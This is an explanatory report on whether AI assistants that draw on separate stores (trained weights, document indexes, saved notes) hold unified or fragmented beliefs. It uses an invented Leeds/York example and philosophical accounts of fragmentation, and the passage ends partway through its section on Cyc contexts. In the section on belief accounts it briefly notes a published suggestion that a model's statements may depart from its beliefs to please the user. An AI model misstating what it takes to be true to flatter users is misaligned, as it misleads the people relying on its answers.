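# Whether modular AI systems with separate knowledge stores hold unified or fragmented beliefs

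## Beliefs, knowledge stores and retrieval

A modular AI system keeps information in more than one store, meaning a part of the system that holds information and can be read or changed separately. A typical assistant combines a neural network trained on a large amount of text with a searchable collection of documents and a file of notes from earlier conversations. Because the assistant draws on different stores in different situations, it can give conflicting answers to the same question. This raises the question of whether its belief state, which is everything it takes to be true at one time and how strongly, is unified or fragmented. Belief is unified when one body of information guides every answer and action, so that changing that information affects all of them. A fragment is a body of information that the system uses and revises separately from the rest. Some philosophers hold that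 human belief is fragmented too.

In an invented example, an office assistant answers questions about the firms its users deal with. One firm recently moved its head office from Leeds to York. The assistant's network learned from text that predates the move, so with search switched off it answers "Leeds". Its document index contains the firm's new letterhead, with a York address, so with search switched on it answers "York". A saved note from last year, which the assistant loads for any travel question, reads "visitors should take the train to Leeds". An employee who asks for the address and then for a ticket may get the York address and a ticket to Leeds.

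One could say that the assistant believes the head office is in York and that the ticket was a slip. One could also say that it believes both locations, that it has no belief on the matter, or that any answer needs a qualifier such as "when it searches". Choosing among these views requires some knowledge of how the stores work and some account of what a belief is.

### Weights, tokens and context

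A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the result and passes it on (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase of training, it learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token given all those before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. A further phase trains the network to follow the format of conversation and to favour answers that people rank as helpful, honest and harmless.

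The firm's name appeared near the word "Leeds" many times in the training text, and the weights shifted until "Leeds" became the likely continuation of a sentence about the head office, without anybody entering the sentence "the head office is in Leeds". Information that a network holds in its trained weights is called parametric knowledge.

The context is the text now in the model's input: the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and anything the surrounding software has added. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, a mechanism called attention updates the numerical representation of each token with information from other tokens, so the same question produces different internal activity when a York letterhead precedes it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish these temporary activations from the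 more permanent weights. They point out that the weights don't change in ordinary use, but examples or corrections in the context still change the answers that follow. The change lasts only as long as the context does. An instance is one run of a model, consisting of its weights and its context, so two instances with identical weights can differ about York.

Retrieving from a store means making some of its content available to the computation that produces an answer. The weights need no separate retrieval step, because every computation the model performs uses them. With a document index, the software turns the question into a query, compares the query with the passages in the index, and copies the few best matches into the context before the model computes its answer. This procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation.

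Notes work in much the same way. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a "memory stream" of plain sentences recording its observations. The stream is long, so the character's program has a language model score the memories for importance and pick out those relevant to the current situation. The selected sentences go into the model's input, and the plan it produces is added to the stream.

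A sentence can therefore sit in a store for months without affecting anything. Its access condition is the situation, question or input in which it becomes available. The York letterhead becomes available when a search query matches it, and the train note becomes available when there is a request about travel.

### How stores differ

Surveys of machine memory often classify stores by location. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes the model's parameters, its context window and external storage. *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists parametric and nonparametric memory alongside the records an agent keeps of its own past runs, such as rewards, failures and workflows. For questions about belief, location matters less than how information gets into a store, what triggers its retrieval, and whether the model can ignore it.

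*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline memory, which changes only during training, from online memory, which can change while the model is in use. The paper's scheme leaves out ordinary pretrained weights and the notes that agents keep, but the distinction applies to them too. Weights usually change only when the developer trains the model again. An index changes whenever someone adds or deletes a document, and notes change during conversation, often because the model itself edits them. The three stores in the example therefore go out of date at different rates and are updated by different parties, so one can contain Leeds and another York without anyone having made a mistake.

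Zhoubian and colleagues also distinguish implicit memory, which has no read, write or lookup interface of its own, from explicit memory, which software can address directly. Weights resemble implicit memory in this respect. An administrator can open the index and find the letterhead, but the network has no Leeds entry to look up, so the administrator can only run it and examine the output.

An assistant can ignore a store in two ways. It may never run a search, so the letterhead has no effect, or the search may put the letterhead in the context and the model may still answer "Leeds". A model cannot answer without using its weights, although text in the context can override what they would otherwise produce.

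Attached modules are small extra networks that hold added information. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) presents them as a compromise between supplying memories as text and training them into the model's weights. Models make imperfect use of memories supplied as text, while memories trained into the weights are hard to update and can conflict with what the model learned before. An attached module leaves the original weights unchanged, but its influence is indirect because its output still has to pass through the model's own attention and computation.

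| Store | How information gets in | What triggers reading | Can the model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Every computation | No, though the context can outweigh them |
| Document index | People or software add and delete files | A search | Yes, by not searching or by answering against the passage |
| Saved notes | The model or the user writes them during use | The start of a conversation, or a matching topic | If they load automatically, only by answering against them |
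| Attached module | Separate training, usually with the main weights frozen | The network's design, sometimes through a router that selects modules | Depends on the design, for instance on a gate that can reject the module's output |

### Three accounts of belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, without implying uncertainty or long reflection. They disagree about what it is to have this attitude.

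Representationalists hold that a subject believes that P when it has an internal representation with the content P that is apt for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what the subject wants. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in a language of thought. This account fits naturally with a picture of memory as a warehouse, where a belief is dispositional while stored and occurrent once retrieved for use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to neural networks, with dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations.

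Written notes fit this account almost too well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, for an agent of the Smallville type, the best candidate for believing that P is having a sentence that says P in the memory stream. Such sentences have meanings, and their presence there helps to cause what the agent does. By that standard, the train note comes close to expressing a belief. The York letterhead is a harder case, since it may be one of a million documents, most of which no search will ever return. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for not counting everything of this sort as a belief. A dictionary carries information about the world, they observe, but it seems doubtful that it knows anything. On their view, a belief is defective simply because it is false, and this standard of correctness does not apply to something that merely carries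 information. They conclude that a network trained only to predict text does not generally have beliefs, and that further training which rewards truthfulness may supply them. If they are right, the letterhead by itself is not a belief of the assistant's, and it could count as part of one only because of what the assistant does with it.

The weights contain no sentences, so a representationalist needs another test for them. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories of representation have converged. An internal state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information, so that changing the state changes the system's behaviour in an intelligible way.

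The format in which a system stores information can also affect how unified its beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing human minds, compares maps with lists of sentences. Moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distance from everything else, but rewriting one sentence in a list leaves the others unchanged until someone works out the consequences. An assistant's notes and documents are literally sentences, so filing a York letterhead doesn't change the train note.

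Dispositionalists hold that to believe that P is to be disposed to act as though P were the case, regardless of internal structure. Someone who believes that P is disposed to assent to P when asked, show surprise if P turns out false, accept what follows from P, and rely on P in carrying out plans. One standard objection is that behaviour also depends on other beliefs and desires. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Another is that a person's behaviour may not reveal what they believe, as with a Muscovite of 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong and kept quiet. Many later dispositionalists therefore include other mental states, such as private thoughts and feelings, in the description of a belief.

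When asked where the head office is, the assistant tends to answer "York" after a search and "Leeds" without one, and it tends to book tickets to Leeds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats a being that has only some of the dispositions typical of a belief as a borderline believer, so the assistant looks like a borderline case of believing that the head office is in York.

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, also look to behaviour, but from the standpoint of an observer trying to make sense of it. For Dennett, a system believes that P if crediting it with that belief, along with suitable others, captures a pattern in its behaviour that would be hard to predict from physics or from the design of its parts. If we suppose that the assistant believes York, we predict its answers after a search but not the tickets it books. If we suppose that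 it believes Leeds, we predict the tickets but not the answers. We can predict both by supposing that it believes York when searching and Leeds when booking, but this interpretation makes the assistant more complicated and less rational. Dennett and Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measures statistically how well a single belief predicts a model's answers.

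Goldstein and Levinstein regard unstable answers as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They offer two possible replies. Each session with a model may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the beliefs may be stable and the model's statements may depart from them, for instance to please the user. The first reply works well enough for an assistant that searches on Monday and not on Tuesday, but it does not explain why the employee got a York address and a Leeds ticket in one conversation. Pleasing the user does not explain that mismatch either, because the ticket was useless to the employee.

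Goldstein and Levinstein also object that current agents begin each session from a blank slate. Saved notes weaken that objection because they carry sentences from one session to the next, but they make it less clear whether the believer is the weights, an instance, or the whole system with its index and notes. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation, and credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs". However, a disagreement between stores belongs to the whole system, because an instance that never runs a search never retrieves York and so contains no disagreement.

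This report uses the word "belief" without implying consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that few theories of belief require conscious experience. Schwitzgebel's theory, however, makes dispositions to have experiences part of believing. Chalmers proposes the term "generalized propositional attitudes" to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. In this looser sense, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

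### Agreement, silence and contradiction

Two stores queried separately with the same question may return the same answer or answers that cannot both be true. It is also possible that only one returns an answer.

The agreement between the weights and the train note about Leeds is weaker evidence of unified belief than it seems. If the developer retrained the network on current documents, the note would stay the same and the two would then differ. Fragments are used and revised separately, so they can still be fragments while their contents match.

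If the index contained nothing about the firm, the assistant would answer "Leeds" from its weights. That answer would be wrong, but it would not conflict with anything in the index. Most stores contain nothing on most subjects, and these gaps need not make a system's beliefs fragmented. A medical index and a railway timetable can belong to one view of the world because their contents can be combined without contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues give the plainest case of contents that cannot be combined this way, a subject that believes both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France, and so violates a basic norm of coherence. New information can fill a gap, but it cannot make the answers "Leeds" and "York" consistent. The system has to withdraw one, rank one above the other, or keep both and use each on different occasions, which is how fragments arise.

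Distinguishing missing information from contradiction takes some care. An index may contain a firm's letterhead but return nothing because the query used the firm's old name. To the user, this looks the same as an index without the letterhead, but the remedy is a better search rather than a new document. A search can return nothing, whereas a network always produces probabilities for the next token, so a fluent "Leeds" may reflect thousands of training sentences or little more than a guess that a Yorkshire firm is based in the county's largest city.

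Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of belief strength that leaves out silence. For the question whether P is the case, they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(P), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(P), and set aside replies that do neither. Strength of belief is then as(P) / (as(P) + ds(P)). To use invented figures, a model that assents with probability 0.90 and dissents with probability 0.10 scores 0.9, and so does a model that assents with probability 0.09, dissents with probability 0.01 and otherwise avoids the question. This is reasonable for weighing assent against dissent, but anyone comparing stores also needs the probability of replies that do neither, since it is the closest thing to silence in a network's answers.

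Whether entries conflict also depends on background assumptions. If the index includes a complete register of the firm's premises and York is missing from it, the omission implies that the firm has no premises there. The train note contradicts the letterhead only if visitors go to the head office. If they go to a warehouse that stayed in Leeds, the York address and the Leeds ticket are both correct.

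## Philosophical accounts of unified and fragmented belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis describes three beliefs he once held about Princeton that could not all be true. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees away from parallel.

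He explains that his system of beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. In one fragment the street ran east-west, in another the railway ran north-south, and in both the two were parallel. No situation drew on all of his beliefs at once, so he believed each of the three sentences but never their conjunction. Once the fragmentation ended, he gave up his earlier beliefs about the two directions and concluded that the street and the railway both run northeast-southwest.

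### Why one set of worlds is not enough

Philosophers often model a person's belief state as a set of possible worlds, the complete ways things could be that the person has not ruled out. The person believes a sentence if it is true in every world in the set. Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran east-west, that the railway ran north-south, and that the two were parallel. No possible world makes all three beliefs true, so a single set for Lewis would be empty. Every sentence is trivially true in all the members of an empty set, so on this model Lewis would believe everything, including that Princeton is in France.

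Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) that adding impossible worlds, in which contradictions hold, doesn't save the single set. Suppose that Lewis, when asked which way is north, points across the street if he is walking along Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. To get between the street and the track, he always walks at right angles to them. It is hard to say how someone who thought the town geometrically impossible would act, but Lewis doesn't act strangely. He acts sometimes like a person with one consistent map and sometimes like a person with another. Egan therefore represents him with two sets of worlds, which amount to N ∩ P and R ∩ P. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin and compares belief to an atlas from which the believer selects a map for each occasion.

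Lewis applies the same treatment to any body of information, including data banks, almanacs and encyclopedias. He counts a sentence as true according to the whole body if it is true according to at least one fragment. A and not-A can then each be true according to the body while "A and not-A" is not, because no fragment contains both. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so keeping the two apart prevents the body from implying every sentence. An inference from one premise is safe because it stays inside a fragment, but an inference from two premises may mix fragments and reach a conclusion that none of them supports. Lewis mentions that the logician Belnap had discussed the same problem for the data bank of a question-answering computer.

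He also considers a stricter rule, under which a sentence counts as true only if every fragment supports it. Under that rule, his old self believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran. The office assistant with its Leeds and York addresses believes both under the lenient rule, provided its stores count as fragments of belief, and neither under the strict rule.

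Robert Stalnaker proposed fragmentation in response to a different problem. If a belief state is a set of possible worlds, a person believes everything that follows logically from their beliefs, so anyone who believes P and "if P then Q" also believes Q. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, quote Stalnaker's answer from his book *Inquiry* (1984) that a person can be in several belief states at once. Believing P means that at least one of those states entails P. Someone who believes P in one state and "if P then Q" in another need not believe Q.

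Egan gives an example of this involving a friend. A thunderstorm cut the power, the television went dark, and the friend went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house, and slapped their forehead when the computer didn't start. The friend had all the necessary information but failed to use it, so ignorance doesn't explain the mistake.

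Different belief states can also guide behaviour at the same time. In a case that Egan adapts from Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One belief state explains his moves and another explains his advice. A model of Ron therefore has to specify which part of his behaviour each fragment guides, as well as when each fragment is active. The same applies to an assistant that states a York address and books a Leeds ticket in a single reply.

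Some failures of logic do not come from separate belief states. An exchange on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog in 2004 concerns a player who knows the rules of chess, sees the position, and still misses the better move. The rules and the position together entail that the move is better, so if fragmentation were the only explanation, the player must have failed to combine them. That seems false of someone looking at the board. In a later post, Schwarz finds fragmentation models more promising than models with impossible worlds, but still calls them "a crude simplification". A language model can likewise have all the relevant facts in its context and draw the wrong conclusion from them, and such an error is not evidence that its beliefs are fragmented.

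### Ten theses about how minds store beliefs

Lewis and Stalnaker describe patterns of belief but leave open what produces them. In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum propose a theory of how the human mind stores information. They contrast five theses they call the Web with five they call Fragmentation. They name the Web after W. V. Quine's picture of belief as one interconnected web, but don't insist that any philosopher has held all five of its theses.

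| Question | The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Where are beliefs? | *Unity*: a single database holds them all | *Isolation*: distinct data structures hold them, and cognitive processes can access each one independently |
| How far does revision reach? | *Quineanism*: revision is sensitive to properties of the believer's whole set of beliefs | *Locality*: updating normally takes place within one fragment at a time |
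| What happens to contradictions? | *Consistency*: when any belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it | *Inconsistency*: P and not-P in one fragment set off a process of revision, but P in one fragment and not-P in another need not |
| Are there duplicates? | *Uniqueness*: storage contains no redundant copies | *Redundancy*: different fragments may hold copies of the same belief |
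| Which beliefs resist change? | *Conservatism*: the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is | *Multiple Resistance*: the beliefs with the most copies resist most |

Each set of theses yields three predictions. According to the Web, new information should remove any beliefs inconsistent with it, other things being equal, whereas Fragmentation implies that people are very likely to store inconsistent information. The Web also implies that recall and reasoning should not usually vary with task-irrelevant features of the situation, but if Fragmentation is right, changing such features should be enough to draw different responses to the same stimulus. Finally, the Web predicts that people should be most reluctant to give up logic and arithmetic, since a change there would force endless changes elsewhere, whereas Fragmentation predicts that they should be most reluctant to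 give up beliefs they identify with, such as the belief that they are good or clever.

Part of the evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in room A that food follows a bell. In room B, the experimenter rings the bell without food until the dog stops salivating, which is called extinction. When the dog returns to room A, it salivates at the bell again without further training. Psychologists call this ABA renewal. Researchers have found it in humans too, in almost every kind of conditioning where they have looked for it, and after as many as 160 extinction trials. The old response can also return in the same place if enough time passes, an effect called spontaneous recovery.

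Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain renewal by supposing that the dog stored the association in a fragment tied to room A. That fragment was inactive during the training in room B, so the training left it unchanged. They explain spontaneous recovery the same way, with a change of time instead of room. They see no clear way for the Web to account for either effect, because it has no duplicates and an irrelevant change of place cannot alter what is accessible in it. They leave open whether conditioning gives the dog associations or beliefs, and invite the reader to substitute either word.

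Their other evidence involves beliefs that people can put into words. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire started, and the next message withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90 percent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, even though over 90 percent of them could recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original report and its retraction, and that questions about causes gave access to the report. This case is closer to the assistant's situation than the dog is, because a withdrawn statement still affects some answers but not others.

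Repeated estimates provide similar evidence. Vul and Pashler asked people what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger after the delay. If each guess drew on everything the person knew, the second should have added only noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the two guesses drew on different fragments with partly independent errors. They do not claim to have proved Fragmentation, and suspect the truth lies between it and the Web.

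An engineered system can satisfy some of the ten theses and not others. The assistant fits Redundancy, because "Leeds" is in both its weights and its train note, and correcting the note doesn't change the weights. It fits Inconsistency less well, because a document index can contain a Leeds letterhead and a York letterhead for years without any process starting to resolve the conflict. By Bendaña and Mandelbaum's standard, such an index is not a fragment, since a fragment maintains its own consistency. They also propose, more speculatively, that when two inconsistent fragments become active together, the mind merges them and deletes or isolates the weaker belief. The software can put the York letterhead and the train note into one context without this happening. The model may favour York in its answer, but the note remains on file and will be loaded again in later sessions.

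### Access tables

Elga and Rayo want to describe what a divided believer will do without guessing at the underlying mechanism. They begin with an example from the 1980s, when computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed the same names and numbers as an ordinary directory but in order of number. A hacker could use one to quickly find out who had a given number. The ordinary directory also contained that information, but finding it meant reading hundreds of pages.

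Human memory can also make information available for one question but not for another. Suppose Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. Saying that Jack believes Beatrice lives there wrongly predicts that he can answer both questions, while saying that he doesn't believe it fails to predict that he can answer the first.

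Elga and Rayo instead give Jack an access table. Each row pairs an "elicitation condition", a situation in which he has to choose what to do or say, with the information immediately available to him in that condition. Together with his desires, the table predicts his actions. An access table for the assistant might look like this, with an extra column for the source of the information.

| Condition | Information available | Where it comes from |
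|---|---|---|
| A user asks for the firm's address, search off | The head office is in Leeds | Weights |
| A user asks for the firm's address, search on | The head office is in York | Document index |
| A user asks for a train ticket to visit the firm | Visitors should go to Leeds | Saved note |
| A user asks which firms have moved recently, search off | Nothing about this firm | None |

Elga and Rayo's own tables have no third column, and they don't assume that different rows correspond to different parts of a mind. They see this neutrality as an advantage because it allows creatures that are built very differently to have the same information under the same condition. Information may even be available without being stored in advance. They cite a comparison with a bookseller's customer who, if the book ships promptly, doesn't care whether it was in the warehouse or printed that morning.

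The conditions in these tables are needed to predict behavior. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. "Believes that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't" is true of both witnesses, so it doesn't predict what either will do. Similarly, "believes both Leeds and York" would also fit a second assistant that gives the Leeds address and books tickets to York, even though the two assistants would need different repairs.

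A more precise version replaces the information in each row with a credence function, which assigns a probability to every possibility. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind as a family of such functions, each tied to a choice condition. In condition c, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility according to the function in row c:

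EU(a) = Σ Crc(w) · U(a, w)

Here Crc(w) is the credence in world w listed in row c, and U(a, w) is the value of doing a if w is the actual world. Suppose the right city is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0, for both addresses and tickets. Answering "York" is then best only if Cr(York) is greater than Cr(Leeds), and booking a ticket to Leeds is best only if Cr(Leeds) is greater than Cr(York). No single credence function can meet both requirements, but a table with two rows can. With different stakes, the conflict can disappear. If York tickets were non-refundable and Leeds tickets free, an assistant with a single credence of 0.6 in York might sensibly answer "York" and book Leeds, so an observer has to know the payoffs before inferring a second row from a mismatch between the answer and the booking.

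Deriving an agent's beliefs from an access table requires a further rule. Elga and Rayo prefer one based on Schwitzgebel's account, which ascribes a belief when the table predicts enough of the dispositions typical of it. Under this rule, the assistant is a borderline case. They reject the more lenient rule, close to Lewis's, that an agent believes whatever appears in at least one row.

They also warn against making the rows too fine. A table with a separate row for every question on every day of the week would fit any behaviour without explaining it. They ask for conditions fine enough to capture as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. For the assistant, "search on" and "search off" meet that standard because they also cover thousands of questions about other firms.

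### When fragmentation is rational

Egan's *Seeing and believing* (2008) argues that some ways of forming beliefs would make it better to be fragmented even for an agent with unlimited processing power. There are reasons to think that some human ways of forming beliefs, possibly including perception, are like this. The talk of healing in *Logic for Equivocators* suggests a different view, that a divided mind is a second-best arrangement people put up with because they can't think about everything at once.

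The argument depends on some sources of belief being unreliable. Suppose an agent's perceptual system is sometimes wrong, but the agent can't help immediately believing what it produces. In a unified agent, each false belief combines with everything else the agent believes and guides everything it does, whereas in a fragmented agent, few inferences can use the false belief and few actions depend on it. Extra processing power would not make the source more reliable, and in a unified agent it would only spread the error faster.

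In the 2021 chapter, Egan compares two agents whose evidence strongly supports P. One is unified and believes not-P, while the other has a fragment that believes P and a fragment that suspends judgement. The fragmented agent is responding better to the evidence, so unity by itself cannot always make a state more rational. Egan also suggests that a philosophy student who becomes convinced that there is no causation might reasonably rely on that belief in seminar discussion and on ordinary beliefs when playing billiards.

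How far this supports fragmentation depends on what else the agent could do. The comparison is between a fragmented agent and a unified one with a bad belief, but an agent that could check its sources and discard what fails would do better than either. Quarantine can also preserve errors. If the assistant's notes are unreliable, restricting them to travel questions keeps their mistake from affecting the address, but it also keeps the letterhead from being used to correct the mistake. Quarantine helps most when the bad information is kept where few decisions depend on it, which requires knowing which information is bad.

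Elga and Rayo put more weight on unity. According to the 2022 version of *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, rationality requires ordinary agents to engage often in trains of thought that make their states of mind more unified, but not to see every logical consequence of their beliefs. This is compatible with Egan's view, since an agent can have good reason to connect most of its beliefs and still keep some separate. Egan adds that some ways of being divided are better than others. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need to think of the streets of New Brunswick, and is in trouble if those are the only streets that come to mind.

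### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* (2014) that talk of fragments only redescribes the puzzling behaviour. In Norby's example, a man called Magellan has beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street with the same structure as Lewis's. A fragmentationist explains Magellan by the law that if you believe that p, you will tend to reason and behave as if p were true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But the only account Norby can find of a fragment being active is that its beliefs are guiding behaviour. Under that definition, the law amounts to the claim that when you tend to behave as if p were true, you tend to behave as if p were true.

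A fragmentationist could specify the conditions under which each belief becomes active, such as recent use or the presence of a cue. The law would then have content, but Norby replies that the conditions would explain the behaviour without the fragments. A weaker law, that believers in p will behave as if p in some circumstances, does not distinguish belief from what Stalnaker calls acceptance. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as if his tooth were gold to keep the conversation going, while knowing that it isn't.

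Norby also doubts that fragments match any real division in the mind. Psychologists have evidence that separate systems handle memories of animals and memories of tools. Yet a picture of an octopus can bring back information about octopuses but not about spiders, even if one system stores both. If the two sets of information conflict, a fragmentationist has to draw a boundary within that system.

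The charge of circularity is much weaker when the believer is an engineered system. The assistant's search log records whether the York letterhead entered the context, and anyone can read the log before seeing the answer. So "When the letterhead is in the context, the assistant answers York" is a prediction that can turn out false, if the model answers from its weights instead. Norby anticipates something like this in a note on human psychology, where researchers find that people may not use knowledge even after it has become active.

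Norby's reply that the conditions make the fragments redundant is harder to answer. The search setting and the rule for loading notes are already enough to predict when the assistant will give each address, but not which answers will change after a correction. If an administrator rewrites the train note, one can predict whether the assistant will also give a different address with search off only by knowing whether the two answers depend on the same copy of the information, which is a question about fragments. Egan similarly holds that a model of a divided believer must include the kinds of evidence each belief state responds to, along with its content and the behaviour it guides. Norby's argument is almost entirely about how information is used, with little about how it is revised.

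The doubt about boundaries also applies to machines. Engineers can identify a store, but a store need not coincide with a fragment. Suppose the firm changed its name when it moved, and one index holds an old contract under the former name and the letterhead under the new one. A query with the old name returns Leeds, and a query with the new name returns York. Replacing either document does not affect the other, so the index contains two fragments. Conversely, a company may keep two copies of its index in different cities, with software that passes every change from one to the other and sends each query to whichever is less busy. For any question about belief, these two stores form one fragment.

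*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* presents a dilemma for fragments, which risk being either too thin to explain anything or refuted by the evidence. If a fragment is just a pattern in the assistant's answers, it explains little, and if it is by definition a database, the renamed firm is a counterexample. Defining a fragment as a set of entries that the system retrieves and revises together avoids both problems, but it requires finding out case by case which entries those are.

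Acceptance is still hard to distinguish from belief. If a user tells an assistant to suppose, for a training exercise, that the head office is in Leeds, the assistant will behave for a while as if it were. We can't tell this from belief by reading a search log, because the supposition and the letterhead are both just text in the context. Norby allows that further conditions on belief, such as how the state arose, might separate the two. The classical view, that people act as if what they believe is true across a wide range of situations, separates them easily, but Norby admits that it seems to offer no account of the Magellan case.

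### Separate storage and limited access

Lewis wrote that his beliefs failed to appear all at once because of something about how he stored them or how he used them, but he did not say which. It can be impossible to tell the two apart from outside. Suppose one assistant has separate databases for addresses and travel, and a switch that sends each question to the matching database. Another assistant has a single database in which every entry is tagged "address" or "travel", and its search returns only entries whose tag fits the question. If the contents are the same, both assistants give the same answer to every question and have identical access tables.

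Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between a mind that has two databases but can open only one at a time and a mind that has one database but can reach only half of it. They distinguish databases partly by the patterns of access they allow. They find the question of what evidence could distinguish bad search from poor organisation interesting, but write that "we have absolutely no idea of how to go about addressing it". *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a journal article on logical omniscience, likewise distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which is based on how thinkers process their representations.

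The best behavioural test is to correct a belief used in both conditions while the subject is in one of them, then check whether the correction carries over to the other. Lewis's belief that the street and the railway were parallel belonged to both of his fragments. If he had one copy of it, and a surveyor had corrected it while he was walking along Nassau Street, he would have given it up on the train as well. With two copies, he might have kept it there. ABA renewal is a test of this kind, since the training in room B fails to remove what the dog learned in room A. But renewal is evidence about the number of copies, not about whether they are in separate stores. A dog with a single memory could store "bell, food, room A" and "bell, no food, room B" and retrieve whichever matched the room. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's definition already counts such a tagged database as fragmented. Their evidence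 counts against a single store that is accessible in every situation, but it doesn't help decide between separate storage and limited access.

Trying a different cue can show that information is stored but the search failed to find it. Norby mentions people who can't name the capital of Oregon until they see the letters "Sal". They had the name in memory, but the question alone didn't retrieve it. An assistant that misses the York letterhead under the firm's old name and finds it under the new one has limited access in the same sense. Failure is harder to interpret, because even after a hundred unsuccessful queries the next one might succeed. Success can also mislead if the new wording switched the search to a different database.

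Experiments can also track where new information is stored. Hupbach and colleagues had people memorise a list of objects and later learn a second list. Some people were reminded of the first session before learning the second list in the same room. When asked for the first list, this group wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first list when asked for the second. People who had no reminder and learned the second list in another room with another experimenter mixed up the lists much less, and equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the reminder reopened the fragment for the first list, so the new objects went into it, while a new room opened a new fragment. A single store with no internal divisions should not produce errors that run mostly one way. Tags could produce them, however, if the reminder caused people to tag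 the new objects as part of the first list.

Engineers can test more directly whether storage is separate by taking one part offline. If the assistant loses its travel database and still gives addresses, the two were stored separately, whereas taking a single tagged database offline would stop both kinds of answer. Engineers can also read the configuration, which shows whether indexes and notes are stored separately, but not whether information in a network's weights is.

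The result affects the repair. With one tagged database, deleting the filter makes every entry available for every question, whereas with two databases someone has to connect them or copy the entries across. After either repair, a search for the firm will return both Leeds and York, and the assistant will still need a way to choose between them.

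## Logical systems built from separate contexts

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as logical sentences and derives answers from them by explicit rules. In the 1980s, researchers in the field had to deal with conflicting entries. Their largest project was Cyc, an attempt to write down the common sense of an ordinary Westerner. It began in 1984 with an initial budget of $50 million, according to Copeland's *CYC*. At first the builders put every fact and rule into a single collection, but this became harder as the collection grew, according to Lenat's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998). In 1989, when the collection passed 100,000 rules, Lenat's team divided it into hundreds of contexts.

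A single collection has the problem with contradictions that Lewis described. It is also cumbersome, since few everyday rules hold without exceptions. Lenat takes the rule "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" and lists more than twenty unstated conditions, including that the person isn't a baby, has a free hand and lives after the invention of the umbrella. With contexts, an author can state such assumptions once for a large group of rules.

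### Formal contexts and microtheories

In 1993 McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, used the formula ist(c, p) to mean that the proposition p is true in the context c. The notation came from R. V. Guha, who did most of the work of building contexts into Cyc and wrote a doctoral thesis on them. Two of McCarthy's examples are:

ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")

ist(U.S. legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

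The number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the first context and 1 in the second. These values don't contradict each other, because the name refers to a different man in each context. The maiden name of Holmes's mother is Jackson in the second context and has no value in the first.

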